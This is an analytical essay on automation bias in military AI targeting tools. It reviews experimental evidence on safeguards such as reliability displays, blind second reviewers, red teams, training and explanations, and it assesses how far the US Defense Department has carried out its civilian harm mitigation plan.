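In 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. A state could also meet this commitment by running a training course, without measuring whether its operators caught more errors afterwards.

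Government experts have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts of their negotiating document, known as the rolling text, have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The rolling text concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and a rule for such weapons would not necessarily protect against automation bias in people who review targets proposed by Maven or Lavender.

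### Lawful targets at greater speed

Faster targeting could make a war more destructive even if every reviewer were unbiased and every target lawful. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find more. Decision-support software makes it easier to find more targets.

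Shereshevsky compares people who produce 100 targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. If each attack were likely to kill two civilians, and this were proportionate to its military advantage, the human process would lead to about 200 civilian deaths a year. If the army attacked every target the software proposed, there would be about 36,500, although each attack would be just as lawful as those in the human process. The proportionality rule requires comparing harm with advantage for each attack separately and sets no limit on the total harm.

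One objection is that each successive attack should bring less advantage. Destroying a tenth ammunition store may matter less than destroying the first, so the rule should eventually prohibit attacks likely to kill civilians. But this works only if commanders lower their estimates of the advantage as the campaign goes on, and experts already disagree about how much harm a given advantage can justify.

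Shereshevsky and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that use decision-support software. The law could presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The second rule would require states to agree on what counts as high value. A fixed limit could encourage defenders to place their forces among civilians, where an attack would be more likely to exceed it.

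Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical, unlike his experiment on strike approvals. It is also unclear how much difference the software makes in an urban war between bitter enemies. An army determined to attack as many targets as possible might cause similar destruction without it, and Shereshevsky thinks settling the question will take further empirical research.

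## Which safeguards reduce these errors

The law requires feasible precautions, so it matters which checks prevent mistakes. A safeguard that only makes analysts more suspicious of every identification will prevent some wrong strikes, but analysts will also miss more real attackers. In signal detection terms, this moves the criterion. A better safeguard also helps analysts tell fighters from civilians, which raises sensitivity. Researchers have tested few safeguards on tasks like targeting, and much of the evidence comes from studies of fingerprint examiners, doctors and pilots.

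### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Combat identification devices are meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet returns one. If no signal comes back, the device displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

In an invented example, a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 10% of the friends' transponders fail, 50 of the 55 people labeled "unknown" are enemies (91%). If 40% fail, 50 of 70 are enemies (71%), so the soldier should want clearer visual evidence before firing. A soldier who doesn't know the failure rate can't make this adjustment.

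Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people identify targets in a simulation, with and without an automated identification aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their threshold for shooting more appropriately as the reliability changed. Participants' trust in the aid predicted how much they relied on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not.

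*Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) found that people relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. This suggests that targeting software should show the error rate next to each identification on the screen instead of leaving it in a manual.

An average error rate can mislead, because software may do well in clear weather and badly in smoke. In a flight simulation by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), some pilots saw continually updated confidence ratings for an aid's advice on icing, while others knew only the aid's overall reliability. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often. In other experiments, operators ignored this kind of information, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

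Knowing about a weakness also doesn't make up for missing information. In another infantry simulation, a ten-second delay in updating the positions of friendly soldiers made a tracking aid much less effective, whether or not participants knew about the delay.

Displaying an error rate takes almost no time, but obtaining a good one takes much more work, because someone has to find out who the people in a sample of images really were. A rate measured in one region may also be wrong for another. At West Point, cadets deferred more to an aid described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate than the other aid they used. Labels assigned by people need error rates too. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that people who don't understand the weaknesses of intelligence analysis may rely too heavily on vague or incorrect conclusions, and so fail to take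 steps that could correct them.

### Judging the picture before seeing the label

A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed faces a similar problem. One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners receive information. They examine the mark from the crime scene and record what they see before they look at the suspect's print. After that, they can make only limited changes to their first record, and must document them. Examiners are not told information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

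Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, showed why withholding background information from analysts might help. In a real criminal case, analysts who knew about the investigation had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor to a DNA mixture. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without the background. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. The disagreement is striking, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide because analysts were not randomly assigned to receive the background information.

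Computer-generated labels can have a similar effect on experts. Fingerprint databases return a list of possible matches, with the most similar print at the top. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) changed the order of these lists without telling the 23 examiners who used them. The examiners were more likely to falsely identify a print as a match if it was near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down. Shuffling the list would remove this cue, but examiners would have to search more.

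An analyst could first watch a drone video with the software's boxes switched off, write down what is visible and rate their confidence. The analyst would then see the boxes and the intelligence, and give a reason for any change to their assessment. This would keep useful context while showing the commander how much of the final judgement came from the video.

However, recording a judgement first can make people too attached to it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

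This seems to make analysts less willing to accept advice in general, more than it helps them tell good advice from bad. That would help when software is worse than its users believe, but could do harm when software correctly detects a child and analysts dismiss the detection. Recording a first judgement also doesn't ensure that people will stick to it, since Holbrook's participants did so and still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. The procedure's most dependable benefit may be the record, which lets an army measure whether its software improves or worsens analysts' decisions.

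Nobody appears to have tested the procedure on military drone video. It would be better suited to assessing a building on a target list than to a live operation, where the analyst often knows why the drone is there before seeing the video.

### Structured analysis and devil's advocates

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to stop analysts from building a case for their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it.

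For the Kabul strike, the table's columns might be "bomber" and "aid worker". Careful loading of containers fits both, so it should count for little. The table would also have made the signs of an ordinary working day harder to overlook.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In Lehner and Adelman's 2008 experiment, the method reduced confirmation bias among participants without experience of intelligence analysis, but not among those with it.

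One reason may be that bias can enter before the analyst fills in the table. If an analyst already sees water canisters as explosives, the table will contain "explosives", and careful comparison will not correct that entry. The simpler aid in the MITRE experiment addressed the interpretation itself by having image analysts write down other possible causes of what they saw. Analysts who did this were misled by a wrong hypothesis far less often. This is the most relevant positive result for aerial images, but the experiment had only five people in each group.

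Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged the answers of several analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, so it would help much less if every analyst had heard the same false warning about a white Corolla.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view. Military "red teams" do this more formally, and may also plan from an enemy's or a civilian's perspective. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person assigned to disagree was less effective than one who really disagreed. Groups with an assigned advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original position. A commander may therefore gain more by hearing from analysts who already have doubts,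 like those watching the Uruzgan convoy, than by appointing someone to disagree.

A challenger also needs access to the original evidence and the authority to delay a strike. A delay can lead to deaths if the threat is real. If most objections are wrong, the team may learn to ignore the challenger.

### A second reviewer who has not heard the label

Independent checking has worked well in fingerprint identification. *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and missed 7.5% of true matches. Several examiners judged each pair without knowing one another's answers, so the researchers could work out that a second, independent examiner would have caught all the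 false matches and most of the missed ones.

Adding a person who sees the same cue is less promising, because both people may leave the monitoring to the computer. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation had not announced.

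Two reviewers who hear the same label are not independent, because a wrong label pushes both towards the same mistake. Suppose an analyst who hears a false "fighter" label accepts it for 50 of 100 civilians, while an analyst who doesn't hear it would call only 10 of them fighters. If a strike requires both reviewers to agree and nothing else links their errors, they would wrongly approve strikes on an average of 25 of the 100 civilians when both hear the label, and 5 when only one does.

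| Two reviewers must agree | Civilians wrongly approved, of 100 | Fighters correctly approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear the label | 25 | 81 |
| Only one hears it | 5 | 72 |

The right-hand column assumes that analysts recognise 90% of fighters with the label and 80% without it. Hiding the label from one reviewer prevents 20 of the 25 wrong approvals, but also leaves nine more fighters unapproved. When reviewers disagree, a team could review the case again instead of dropping the target, which would identify some of those fighters but take longer.

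In practice, a second review would probably help less, because both reviewers may be looking at the same blurred figure. One of them could avoid this by checking a different source, such as an older satellite image or a list of schools. A reviewer who hears the first analyst's conclusion also loses some independence, even without seeing the original label. Researchers have not published a test of this kind of review on drone strikes, but an army could run one on old footage without risking lives.

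### Training people to expect errors

In the experiment with two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a warning reminds people to check the instructions on the screen, and no instruction appears when the software misses something.

Practice with failures may work better than a lecture. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant. Those who experienced failures of the automated aid during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though still not everything they should have. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's related finding that people make more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Trainers can insert errors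 into exercises, but the targeting software itself should not be made less accurate for this reason.

Training has also reduced confirmation bias outside the military. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) found that a single session with a video or a computer game reduced several biases, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. But they measured bias mainly with questionnaires, so a drone analyst who does well on a similar test might still mistake a shovel for a rifle on a night shift.

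Proposals for military training go back at least to *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification (2008)*, which sets out a research agenda for teaching soldiers to overcome wrong expectations under stress. The West Point cadets' better results are encouraging, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of their training.

War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* proposes monitoring operators' performance as well as the AI's. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. Hidden test cases could show whether target reviewers are catching errors, as long as nobody could mistake a test for a real target. The tests would take some of the reviewers' time, and reviewers might learn to recognise them.

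### Do explanations improve accuracy?

Software can explain an identification by highlighting the pixels that influenced it, listing its sources or giving reasons in words. A good explanation should help an analyst accept correct identifications and reject wrong ones, but a persuasive explanation may make the analyst more likely to accept both.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that, in tasks involving written text, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The human and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

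In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from their records and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased and might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because of a patient's age. The models' explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced their diagnoses.

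| AI advice | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models, even though the highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease. An analyst might similarly take highlighting on a man's hands as evidence of a rifle, when it shows only which part of the image the software relied on.

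Explanations are more useful when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to verify. For a target like the school in Minab, a helpful display would show the date of the database entry beside an old and a new satellite image. A written explanation that the building matches a known military site would only repeat the label.

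The *Black Box Warfare* experiments showed that more information can make people more likely to accept software's proposals in a targeting task. They did not show whether more information makes decisions more accurate.

### The American plan and what remains of it

In August 2022, the US Department of Defense adopted its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which has 11 objectives and 133 actions. Objective 5 deals with misidentification and lists confirmation bias as a possible cause. Regional and other major commands were to set up red teams, train staff about bias before deployment, and publish rules on positive identification that covered sources and levels of certainty. The Army was to open a red-team school.

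The table compares Objective 5 with the evidence on each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Evidence from targeting or similar tasks | Evidence from other fields | In Objective 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing an aid's reliability | Better-adjusted reliance | Mixed | No |
| Judging before seeing the label | None known | Less agreement with AI, right or wrong | No |
| Structured analysis | Large gain from writing down alternatives, in one small experiment | Little benefit from competing hypotheses | For review |
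| Red team or devil's advocate | None known | Assigned dissent weaker than real dissent | Yes |
| Second reviewer without the label | None known | Strong for fingerprints | Not specified |
| Bias training | No direct test known | Some improvement | Yes |
| Explanations of AI advice | Greater acceptance; accuracy unknown | Mixed | No |
| Monitoring operators | Proposed | Airports use test images | No |

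The plan relied most on red teams and training, which are easy to order, but little direct evidence supported them. It let commanders adapt the measures and did not require red-team members to judge the images before hearing the main team's view. Under a separate objective, the plan also called for adding information about civilians to national intelligence databases, which might do more than bias training to prevent a strike based on an outdated entry.

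According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Army held its first new red-team course in autumn 2023. Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals. But in February 2025 the watchdog rated Objective 5 only partially complete, and it later changed this to "at risk" as work stopped. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors. By the end of September 2025, the military had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives.

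The watchdog also criticised the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, for not standardising the level of confidence in intelligence that a commander needs to establish positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the relevant action required only that military doctrine use common terms for certainty. The plan's wording supports the Joint Staff, although common terms are of limited use if one command requires "high confidence" for a strike and another does not.

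It would also be hard to tell whether the measures worked. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended setting performance goals and measuring the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. The Army later stopped funding a database meant to collect reports of civilian harm in a standard form, after test users found it unusable.

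Staff cuts have removed much of the remaining capacity. Rose and Allam report that the programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists to function, but had one left when the war with Iran began. Its leaders had warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". Some of the programme's staff had acted as red teams and challenged proposed strikes, but this doesn't prove that the missing staff would have caught the error at Minab.

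The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past harm, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse reports that it had given basic training to 212 people before the cuts, and that officials say its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* says the Defense Department's watchdog found violations of policy and federal law. The watchdog itself wrote more cautiously that the department "may not comply" with its civilian harm policy, which the law requires it to have.

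In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. Commanders supported the idea, and by August officials expected a partial revival. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters, Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*. More staff would not automatically bring back the Army's red-team courses. The Joint Staff said in January that it was exploring a replacement with the University at Albany.
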